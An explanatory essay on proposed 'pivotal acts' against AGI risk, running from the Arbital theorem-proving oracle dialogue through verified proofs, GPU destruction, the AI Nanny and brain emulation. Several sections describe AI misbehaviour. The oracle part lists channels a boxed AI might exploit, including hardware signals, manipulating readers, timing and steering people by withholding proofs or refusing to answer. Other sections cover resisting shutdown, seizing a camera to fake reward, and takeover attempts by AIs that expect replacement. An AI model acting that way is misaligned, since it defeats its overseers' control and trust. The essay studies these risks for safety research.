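An AI that only proves theorems is the standard example of a system that seems safe but can't end the acute risk period. In Arbital's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds much safer to her than one that acts in the world. Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm, and Alice closes them off one at a time until the AI can only submit proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics.

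### Closing the channels

Bob first objects that an AI with the wrong goals won't stick to answering questions just because its makers wanted it to. "Do nothing except answer questions" is itself a goal that somebody has to specify, and it is hard to formalize. The restriction also makes the AI less useful. An AI that can build its own nanotechnology could protect people from later AIs, at least for a while, but getting that protection from answers alone is much harder. The operators could ask the oracle for the code of a genie, but an oracle that can write it is no easier to build safely than the genie. Bob wouldn't accept the loss of usefulness for an oracle that was only 0.01% safer than a genie, or 99.9% as hard to build.

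Alice therefore tries to make the oracle a lot safer:

1. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for the answers. The AI can no longer build or move anything, so people have to carry out its ideas themselves. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on electrons flowing through the AI's own transistors, and that something much smarter than people might find a use for that.
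2. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulated computers and tells it nothing about the real hardware. It would now struggle to send hidden signals, but it also can't help with questions about that hardware. Bob replies that it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers.
3. She keeps it ignorant of humans, which makes manipulation harder and also rules out questions about medicine or politics. Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal about its makers from its own code.
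4. She cuts each answer to a few bits and fixes the moment at which it comes out. A few bits are too short for a persuasive message, and the AI can't signal by answering early or late. It also can't deliver a design or explain anything.
5. A few bits are still enough to choose between two policies, so Alice suggests asking which one is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob says that nobody could trust the answer. An AI with bad goals might coordinate with a future hostile AI and pick the policy that helps it.
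6. Alice finally has people choose the theorems in advance. The AI submits a proof, a simple program checks it and outputs 1 or 0, and thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the checker. Nobody has to trust the AI's judgement any more, but nobody can ask for it either, and mathematicians never see the proof.

Bob agrees that this system might work. If the checker has no bugs and ZF is consistent, the AI can't get a 1 for a false theorem. Its only remaining choice is whether to submit a proof it could have found, which gives it a little influence if people ask many questions. With ten provable theorems, for example, the AI could produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to withhold, and people might act differently on each pattern.

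But Bob adds that the machine is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the machine could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob considers this the familiar mistake of adding one more contribution to a big pool. He guesses that if MIRI had always had the machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems and rarely know exactly which one they want to prove. Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems, but then it could influence how people design future AIs, and Bob worries that it would introduce a hidden trick that lets it take over.

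Nobody knows how to end the acute risk period by learning that chosen theorems are provable. Arbital advises anyone who proposes a restricted AI to spell out how they would use it to save the world, because the details tend to reveal that the AI isn't very safe or isn't very useful. Bob's estimate of a week or a month covers only one small research group, so it doesn't rule out a use in some other field. Anyone who could name the right theorems would have a strong candidate for a weak pivotal act, since Bob has granted that the machine might be safe.

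### AI mathematics in 2026

Alice's prediction about mathematics now looks fairly good. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that each selected result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

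Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean does roughly the job of the checker in Alice's machine. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs. OpenAI planned to add more over time, which may explain part of the difference.

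Outsiders have confirmed much less than OpenAI has published. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that nobody has put into Lean, which are more than half of the total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

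A Lean proof settles only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, and two of OpenAI's most famous claims ran into trouble there:

- In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.
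- In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Five physicists checked the claim. As Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain, a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced. The first formal theorem was a bit too weak. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Peter Woit of Columbia University disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, arguing that the official problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved.

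The users of Alice's machine would have a worse version of the same problem. They would have to write the theorem correctly before they asked, and they would get a 1 or a 0 with no paper to compare it with.

The evidence so far favours Bob on sufficiency. These theorems have done nothing to stop a careless developer from building an AGI, and it is hard to see how they would. Even within physics, the mathematician and physicist Edward Witten doubts that the Yang-Mills proof will change how physicists work, though he calls it a "very important milestone", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But the results are only a few months old, and useful applications of mathematics can take decades to appear.

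Bob's argument that thinking up theorems is the slow part holds up less well. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the problems it worked on, since the questions were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can now do some of the work that Bob thought the machine would leave to humans, but an AI that chooses its own theorems breaks the rule that made the machine safe.

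OpenAI didn't build its model under the oracle's restrictions. The model wrote whole papers for people to read, and OpenAI published summaries of some of its reasoning. The Yang-Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages, whereas Alice's machine would have output only a single 1. The 2026 results show that AI can prove hard theorems, but they provide little evidence about whether a superhuman prover with bad goals would be safe to run.

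### Getting whole answers out of the box

Knowing that a good design exists is much less useful than having it. A 2022 proposal aimed to get such a design from an AI with bad goals without letting the AI influence what the design contains.

The proposal starts from a setup like Alice's, which works for a class of problems called NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which a certificate can quickly confirm a "yes". One example is whether any route through 100 given towns is under 500 kilometres. Such a route is a certificate, because anyone can add up the distances. A "no" is harder to confirm, because no single route shows that all the others are too long.

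Interactive proofs can confirm many more answers. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak checker, who makes random choices that the prover can't see. In a common illustration, the prover tells a colour-blind checker that two balls have different colours. The checker hides the balls behind their back, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the checker can be almost certain that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

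With this method, the checker can in principle confirm answers to every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, so the checker can confirm "no" answers to NP problems as well as "yes" answers. PSPACE even includes perfect play in generalized versions of many games. The AI still has to be able to find the answers, and the proposal leaves open how much extra computing the AI would need to take part in the exchange.

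People can then recover a whole design one bit at a time:

1. They ask whether there is a design shorter than a certain length, and repeat the question with other lengths until they know the length of the shortest one.
2. They ask whether a design of that length starts with 0. A proven "yes" sets the first bit to 0, and a proven "no" sets it to 1.
3. They ask the same question about the second bit, given the first, and continue to the end. A design of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 questions, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length.

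The AI must prove the "no" answers too. If it only had to prove the "yes" answers, it could hold back a proof at step 2 and push people toward a design that starts with 1 and suits its own purposes. When it has to prove both, it can still refuse to answer, but the only design it can produce is the alphabetically first of the shortest ones. A commenter on Arbital's entry had raised a simpler version of this method and warned that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

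The proposer thought refusal might be a fatal problem. If people react to each refusal by asking something else, the AI can steer them toward a plan it likes. They could fix their questions in advance, but then they would already need to know how to end the acute risk period. They could also stop using an AI that seems to be holding back, but that only works if they can tell how hard each question is.

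A commenter on the proposal doubted that the box would be much use for a pivotal act. The commenter said it might confirm that a nanosystem meeting a specification exists, but building one could still be extremely hard. The proposer replied that this objection applies to the simpler setup and that people could extract the full design bit by bit. That would supply the missing design, but people would still have to write the specification, which the proposer named as the main obstacle.

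Of the uses the proposal lists, the box could clearly find software vulnerabilities, break codes and design programs to a specification, but the proposer thought that none of these would be sufficient. Nanotechnology would be sufficient, but the proposer didn't know whether anyone could write a mathematical specification for it. Even with a specification, the extracted design might be dangerous in a way the specification failed to rule out, although the AI wouldn't have chosen it for that reason.

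### Proofs about plans for the real world

In 2022, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed writing specifications for the physical world, with the explicit goal of ending the acute risk period. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple asked how to build an AI system that would end that period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks worse than those people already face.

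davidad's plan begins with a mathematical model of the world that people fully understand and that covers everything relevant to ending the acute risk period. AI would help write the model, and people would review it. People would then define features of the future, chosen so that humanity very probably survives if they all stay close to zero. Next, an AI would search for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A checker would have to prove that the policy performs well and stays within the safety limits. AI could make the checker faster but couldn't affect whether its results were correct. The policy would run for a limited time, perhaps several decades, while people worked on a more ambitious solution to alignment. davidad thought that if one of his assumptions failed, people would notice before they deployed anything, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe.

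A commenter restated part of the plan as a theorem that a certain policy will put on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and have no other large-scale effect. Since nobody has a perfect model of the world, the theorem has to hold with high probability in every model in a range that people hope includes one close to reality.

The guarantee is only as good as that hope. Let e be the highest chance of harm that the proof allows in any of the models, and let d be the chance that reality lies outside all of them. Then

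chance of harm ≤ e + d.

If the proof limits the risk to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the models are all wrong, the total risk could be just over 1%, and a stricter proof would barely reduce it. A powerful search could increase the risk by finding policies that look safe only because the models are wrong. The commenter also raised this, and added that finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI.

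This plan also gives up the oracle's main protection, which is that Alice's machine outputs one bit and destroys everything else. davidad's system outputs a policy that people run, and he expected it to build planetary-scale infrastructure. The plan comes much closer to a sufficient act than Alice's machine does, but its safety depends on a model of the physical world as well as a proof checker.

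In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues published a paper on this general approach, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". By then he was leading Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency promised a platform for storing formal models and specifications and checking proof certificates on an early version of the programme's website.

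The programme had a more modest goal than davidad's draft. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme (May 2026), says the original thesis aimed to show that advanced AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeeper" systems that check it. Ammann doesn't present the programme as a way to end the acute risk period. If every developer accepted such gatekeepers, that might come close to ending it, but the effect would result from the agreement rather than the proofs.

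Its own backers now consider that route unlikely. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will instead try to make society more resilient. ARIA adds that fast progress has falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", which matters because a gatekeeper can't check an AI that people run without it.

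ARIA also dropped a planned phase in which a dedicated team would develop AI for the workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he now expects commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase to its tools for modelling and proof. davidad later became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

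The programme has mostly built groundwork so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The main toolkit is still under development, and the programme's demonstrations now focus on cybersecurity. In 2025, davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In an earlier programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, the work of proving grew too fast as systems got larger.

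AI may be removing that difficulty. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines of code, in 11 days. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts concluded the proof worked, and that by November Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. ARIA has put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. If these projects succeed, many important systems will be harder to attack, but a careless developer could still train a dangerous AGI behind a verified firewall.

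## Destroying the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's most frequent example of a sufficient act is for an AGI to build self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that melt every GPU in the world and do nothing else. Even a careless developer can't train an AGI without chips, so this act, unlike building a theorem prover, would stop both the rival lab that is six months behind and the open-source group that might otherwise destroy the world a year later.

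Yudkowsky doesn't advocate melting the world's GPUs. In *AGI Ruin*, he calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of what someone would have to do. In his debate with Ngo, he gave another reason for using the example. He believes that every act strong enough to qualify lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without being dismissed as extremists. If someone objects to the example, he can say that he doesn't plan to do it. He has a different act in mind, which would be just as unacceptable politically but for which an AI would be easier to align. He doesn't name that act, so others can't check how much the GPU example overestimates the power needed.

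He also uses the example to test alignment proposals by asking how a proposal would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many proposals turn out either to cover only systems too weak to do this, or to allow strong systems without making them easier to align.

### Why it can't be the minimal act

Yudkowsky would have to recommend melting GPUs if it were the minimal act, meaning one that takes only as much power and alignment as necessary. He thinks it takes more alignment than necessary, because the machines would operate in the open world and the AGI would have to get far too many details right. Suppose an act depends on 100 separate details and the AGI has a 99% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An act with only 20 such details has about an 82% chance, so it is much safer even if both acts need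 an equally powerful AGI.

To melt the GPUs, the system would have to do four things:

1. It would have to invent machines that no human engineer knows how to build. This is the clearest case of dangerous cognition. An AGI that can design machines to reach every GPU on Earth can also design machines to reach every person, and its operators would have authorised it to build them.
2. Its machines would have to work in an open environment that includes people who want to keep their computers. Coping with weather and walls is engineering. Getting past people who defend a data centre means predicting and outwitting them, which is the kind of thinking that a behaviorist genie isn't allowed to do.
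3. It would have to tell its targets from everything else. Recognising a chip is not dangerous thinking, but errors in either direction are costly. A conservative concept of "GPU" would spare unfamiliar kinds of AI chip. If the world had 10 million AI chips and a dangerous AGI took 50,000 to train, missing 1% of them would leave enough for two such projects. A broader concept might also destroy the chips in hospital scanners.
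4. It would have to stop when it was done. Stopping takes no extra ability, but the AGI can never be certain that it has found the last GPU, just as the car painter can never be certain that every car is pink. It therefore has a reason to keep its machines searching and copying themselves.

The first two require dangerous cognition. The third and fourth mostly require alignment, and both would be easier for an act in a closed, familiar setting.

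Developers also couldn't rehearse the act. They usually train an AI through a huge number of attempts, most of which fail harmlessly, but Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AGI would have to learn on safe practice tasks, and its restraint would then have to hold the first time it attempted the real task.

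He also argues that people couldn't make up for this by checking the plan, because the AGI would rely on facts about the world that they don't know. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing it, as with the route through 100 towns, so needing an AGI to find a plan doesn't prove that people can't check it. But there is no such simple check for machines released into the world.

### Two strawberries on a plate

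The GPU example shows roughly how powerful the system has to be. Yudkowsky uses the strawberry task, mentioned earlier with davidad's plan, as the standard for how well people have to be able to direct it. The AGI has to put the two matching strawberries on a plate, have no other large effect and then stop. Copying strawberries wouldn't end the acute risk period, but a developer who could get an AGI to do it safely would presumably be much closer to getting a sufficient act done safely.

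Copying a strawberry cell for cell is too hard for a weak, harmless AI. No laboratory can do it, so the AGI would have to invent new biotechnology, and a system that can do that could probably invent something lethal too.

The AGI also has to aim at the strawberries themselves. According to *AGI Ruin*, no known training method reliably points a system at particular things in the world, rather than at what its sensors report or the reward it receives. An AGI trained on images from a camera above the plate might therefore learn to produce the right image, like the robot that only seemed to have put a block into a slot. A very capable one might take control of the camera and prevent anyone from interfering with it.

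Then the AGI has to stop. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to cause it, and didn't find one. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. Yudkowsky writes that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compares training a strong general reasoner to make an exception for shutdown to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer on problems it has practised, but is likely to return to ordinary arithmetic on new ones.

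None of this requires the AGI to know everything humans value. A microscope can show whether two strawberries have the same cells. Yudkowsky thinks a sovereign would have to learn what makes a life good, which he considers far too complicated to teach on the first try. If developers can't even get an AGI to make the strawberries safely, the complexity of human values isn't the reason. The condition about other large effects may still require some knowledge of human values, though, since Christiano saw little hope of specifying "do no harm" without predicting what people would call harm.

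Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disagrees that this would be so hard. He thinks that aligning an AI on a goal like duplicating a strawberry isn't very difficult in principle. He also expects AI systems to resemble humans more than Yudkowsky expects, because they learn mostly from text that humans wrote. Such an AI would probably understand the order much as a person would. That answers only part of the worry. Yudkowsky's doubts about shutdown concern the AGI's motivation, and an AGI can understand an order perfectly without being motivated to follow it.

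For a real act, he would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He believes nearly all the difficulty is in making it less than nearly certain that everyone dies, and that a developer who managed this could get the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort.

### The AI Nanny

A few years before Yudkowsky wrote about the minimality principle, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed using an AGI to hold back other AI. In a 2011 article, he suggested building a "powerful yet limited" AGI to keep things on the planet under control while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, a period of runaway change driven by superhuman AI. He called it an AI Nanny and thought building one was probably feasible. In his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until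 It's Better Understood?*, the Nanny has mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance.

Goertzel's purpose was delay, which according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* could last for a fixed time, until certain conditions were met, or forever. Another version of the entry lists some of the features he wanted. The Nanny would reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it to, prevent any technology that would hinder it, and hand over control to another AI at a predetermined time.

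Melting the GPUs is a single task, while the Nanny would govern for as long as the delay lasted. The Nanny is more likely to be sufficient, because it would still be watching when someone built a new chip factory. But it is also more dangerous. Watching the whole population gives it a reason to model people in detail, and it would try to prevent anything that hindered it, which could put it in conflict with its operators. It also has to give up power on schedule, which raises the problem of the AGI that won't stop, in this case one that already governs the world.

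Early critics doubted that the limits would make the project easier. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, an older name for AI that reliably benefits humanity. When Althaus posted Goertzel's article on LessWrong (*LINK*, 2011), Vladimir Nesov replied that a Nanny seemed even harder than Friendly AI, because all the usual difficulties applied and the Nanny also had to fulfil a specific wish. Alexey Turchin liked the general idea but objected in *First human upload as AI Nanny* that Goertzel's version is still superintelligent and not easy to control. He looked for the simplest AI that could monitor the whole world, and proposed basing it on a human upload.

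Nesov's objection contradicts Arbital's argument for task-directed AGI, that a specific order makes alignment easier because people have less to describe. Which is right depends on the order. "Keep things under control" covers most of human life, so a Nanny would have to know a great deal about what people want, much more than an AGI that only guarded chip factories. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly complained that people use "pivotal act" both for gaining control of the world forever and for keeping any other AGI from gaining it for the foreseeable future. The commenter thought the second might be much easier.

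### What a short lead leaves

An act has to happen before rivals have dangerous AGI of their own. Yudkowsky's estimates of the first developer's lead range from three months to three years, and he mentions six months most often. Epoch AI's recent measurements are near or below the bottom of that range. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, and since early 2024 the lead in general capability has changed hands about every seven weeks.

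Suppose a developer with a new AGI needs six weeks to design an act and four weeks to perform it. These figures are invented and probably optimistic. The developer can use the rest of its lead for checking.

| Lead | Length in weeks | Weeks left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 104 | 94 |
| Six months | 26 | 16 |
| Four months | 17 | 7 |
| Seven weeks | 7 | none (3 weeks short) |

A developer can't skip the design or the act itself, so a short lead leaves less time for checking. The AGI could speed up the design, but people would then have to review unfamiliar machinery more quickly, and they would be relying on the system they were trying to check.

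The leader also has less time than its lead in capability suggests, because a careless rival doesn't stop to check anything. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky describes the problem as getting dangerous things right on the first try before much easier technologies spread and kill everyone. If the leader spends eight months on safety and a rival four months behind spends none, the rival switches on its AGI four months before the leader is ready.

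The seven-week figure may make the situation look worse than it is. It measures how long a model remains the best, and its replacement may be only slightly better. Two labs that keep overtaking each other could both be a year ahead of everyone else, and they would have that year if they agreed to cooperate. The four-month figure is harder to discount this way, because once somebody releases a model for anyone to download, no agreement among a few labs covers everyone who has it.

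A developer can choose an act, write the specification and build tools for checking before its lead begins, while its AI is still too weak to be dangerous. With a four-month lead, a developer that started looking for an act only after building an AGI would probably run out of time, so a short lead is a good reason to search early.

### How much time the act would buy

People would still know how to make AI chips after the existing ones were destroyed. Factories could start again unless the AGI destroyed them too or left machines behind to guard against new ones, and guarding permanently would mean the task never ends. Better algorithms would also shorten the delay. Suppose a dangerous AGI needs 100,000 chips on the day of the act and researchers halve that number every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough, and a small, unnoticed workshop could supply them. Yudkowsky says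 in *AGI Ruin* that the deadline lifts only if progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. Melting the GPUs once would leave researchers free to work on algorithms, though with much less hardware to test them on.

It is also unclear how much time would be enough. Yudkowsky doesn't think any of the difficulties on his list would be impossible to solve with 100 years and unlimited retries. Delaying AGI would give people more time but no retries, because a failed attempt at a powerful AGI would still kill everyone. He writes that either a time limit with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrible threat by historical standards. Even a permanent end to the race would therefore leave people with the problem of having a single try.

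Time could also run out when no rival is left. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg assumes away almost every other problem to show how. In his scenario, people with artificially enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that uploads them and removes all pressure from competing projects. It keeps them sane and guarantees that any sovereign AI they launch will pursue the goal they give it. They already have a popular proposal for a sovereign and plan to analyse it at leisure. A majority can vote to launch the sovereign or to take away members' votes.

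The most recently enhanced members then realise that their latest enhancement has changed their values. They will probably lose their votes if the others find out, so they want to launch the sovereign soon, while they can still influence how it works. As the most advanced minds in the group, they may be persuasive enough to get their way. The sovereign's goal could have a serious flaw that nobody has looked for. Cederborg argues that being good at making an AI pursue a goal doesn't make people good at finding flaws in the goal, just as being able to put a man on the Moon doesn't mean being able to predict how the project will affect society.

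Cederborg gives a real example of such a flaw. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to have an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. One fairly prominent version gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for many years. He considers the outcome implied by this version massively worse than extinction.

Cederborg acknowledges that every detail he adds makes the scenario less likely, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. In his second scenario, which needs fewer unusual assumptions, a limited AI answers to a large population of ordinary people, who can launch a sovereign by a two-thirds majority in a referendum. A group that has the votes now but is shrinking every year has a reason to launch the sovereign it prefers before it loses that majority. A similar conflict could follow the destruction of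 the world's chips, since whoever controlled the AGI would probably also control most of the remaining AI hardware. Cederborg's remedy is to start analysing possible goals for a sovereign now, which a developer could do whether or not it intended to carry out an act.

### Defending against AGIs that others build

If nobody stops rival projects, some of them will build AGIs that the rest of the world has to defend against. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that the case for striking first depends on attack being easier than defence. If molecular machines could protect people as easily as kill them, building the protection would make at least as much sense, and it would avoid any harm from planning a unilateral attack.

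Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, doubts that humans with obedient AIs could defend themselves against a power-seeking AGI. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he considers a world of "helper AIs" that do what their human supervisors want. Sooner or later, someone makes an autonomous AGI that ruthlessly seeks power, by accident or on purpose. Everyone else must either prevent that, presumably through governance, or be able to defend themselves against the AGI. Byrnes is strongly pessimistic about their chances and calls this probably his biggest single reason for not believing in the helper-AI vision, though he adds that reasonable people can disagree.

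People who let their AIs make fast decisions for reasons that no human follows will outcompete people who insist on understanding each step, so human control could quickly drop to almost nothing. Byrnes also accuses some optimists of making incompatible assumptions, because they imagine helpers under very close human supervision when they think about safety, but the same helpers working at full machine speed when they think about competition.

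Byrnes thinks that autonomous AIs with good values would be a better match for a ruthless AI. They could develop technology, copy themselves and improve themselves without waiting for a human, and might also be able to prevent bad AIs from being created. Designers of a task-directed AGI try to leave out these abilities. If he is right, a developer who chooses a limited AGI for safety gets a system poorly suited to open-ended defence, and needs an act that makes such defence unnecessary.

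The first dangerous AGIs may be easier to resist than the one Byrnes has in mind. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its makers to shut it down or replace it may attempt a takeover even when it will probably fail, and that other AIs may misjudge their chances. Defenders might then face several weak attacks before a strong one and could learn from them. They wouldn't get this practice from an AI that can wait without risking shutdown or replacement.

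Byrnes has mixed feelings about his own alternative. He expects that once autonomous AIs reach roughly human level, people will lose all influence over the future within years, except where the AIs choose to consult or protect them. The AIs' values would then be a single point of failure for everything, and he thinks most people alive today wouldn't want to take that risk.

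## Copying or enhancing human researchers

Melting the world's GPUs would give human researchers more years to solve alignment. An AGI could instead let them do more work each year by copying their minds onto computers that run much faster than a brain. This technique, called whole brain emulation, involves scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works.

### Five thousand years in six months

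Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers uses a behaviorist genie, an AGI that can build molecular machines but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AGI works out how to do this without simulating a whole human brain as a test. The operators then upload the researchers, who think 10,000 times faster than before.

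Running at 10,000 times human speed, the fifty uploads do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. If the developer has a six-month lead and runs them for all of it, each upload lives through 5,000 years. Without uploading, the same fifty people would do 25 researcher-years of work in that time.

The 5,000 years probably matter more than the 500,000 researcher-years. A very rich government could hire 500,000 researchers for a year, but none of them could spend a decade on a theory, find the mistake in it and start again. The uploads could spend a century checking a design while less than four days passed outside. But experiments wouldn't speed up as much. If training an AI took a week on ordinary computers, the uploads would wait 192 years for the result, so most of their work would have to be theory.

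The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, but uploading counts as sufficient because it frees them from the pressure of the AI race and gives them time to check their work. This assumes that alignment researchers mainly lack time. If they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, they may work for 5,000 years and still produce an answer that is elaborate but wrong.

Some people who think a pivotal act is necessary prefer uploading to destroying hardware. One of them suggests running thousands of copies of the best thinkers, who would monitor AGI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. That could end the acute risk period before anyone solved alignment, with much less destruction than melting every GPU.

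An AGI built for uploading might also be easier to align. It would work in a laboratory on people who had agreed to the procedure, so it wouldn't have to outwit anyone, and its job would end once the fifty uploads were running.

### What could go wrong

A closed laboratory reduces the number of details the AGI has to get right, but a system that can design a molecular brain scanner can probably also design a molecular weapon. The ban on modelling minds is also hard to apply here, because the AGI needs detailed knowledge of neurons but should have little knowledge of what billions of them do together. At some point between one neuron and a whole brain, a test simulation becomes a mind, and the operators would have to decide in advance how much of a brain the AGI may simulate.

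The AGI can't run a whole human brain as a test, so the first such test is the first person the operators upload. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 post, explains why errors might be hard to notice. Its author worked out many of the estimates with Anthropic's AI Claude, so they are rough. An emulation requires a scan of a particular brain and the rules by which neurons compute and change. Scientists know the rules for milliseconds fairly well, but they know much less about how neurons change over hours and days, which is how people learn. Antidepressants, sleep loss and single genetic variants can affect memory, mood or style of thinking, so slightly wrong rules could plausibly do the same. According to the post, the upload could quite possibly be "effectively drunk or insane".

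Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could go back for information the scan missed. If the copy ran at 10,000 times normal speed, a personality change that normally takes a year would take 53 minutes.

Even a perfect upload could become dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* treats a true human emulation as an AGI that is aligned or mostly aligned, with a solid chance of ending the acute risk period. But the uploaded person would be extremely powerful and cut off from humanity. While the operators slept for eight hours, the uploads would live through nine years. They could fall out with each other or lose interest in the project, much as the values of Cederborg's enhanced people changed as their minds did. The operators could pause or slow the uploads, but would lose some of the advantage they hoped for.

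Brain scans could also help someone else build a dangerous AI. Arbital's examples of existential catastrophe include one in which a complete scan of a human brain reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, and somebody quickly turns them into a brain-like AI with the wrong goals. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* argues that the danger begins long before anyone has a complete scan, because researchers will be able to copy some useful part of human intelligence well before they can copy a person, and AI companies will use whatever works. It guesses that solving about 5% to 95% of the problems would do harm and that only solving nearly all of them would help.

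Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers can train a program to replace a part of the brain they don't understand, but the program may not work the way the human part did. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually turn into something else. The author isn't a neuroscientist and describes these opinions as mostly recent. He acknowledges that mapping the brain's wiring without trying to work out its learning rules may do more good than harm.

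An AGI that created fifty uploads from scratch inside one secure project could avoid years of published partial results. According to the same post, a leakproof human project is somewhat implausible, and an AGI project would also have scans worth stealing. But if rivals are only months from AGI, a leak would help them less than it would today.

### What researchers can copy today

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there wasn't one. A developer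 who wants a researcher's judgement on a new problem needs an emulation.

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. Researchers have done better at mapping the wiring between neurons, which they do by slicing and photographing a dead brain.

| Organism | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, in about ten maps | About half of the neurons | Basic movement |
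| Fruit fly | Whole brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming circuits |
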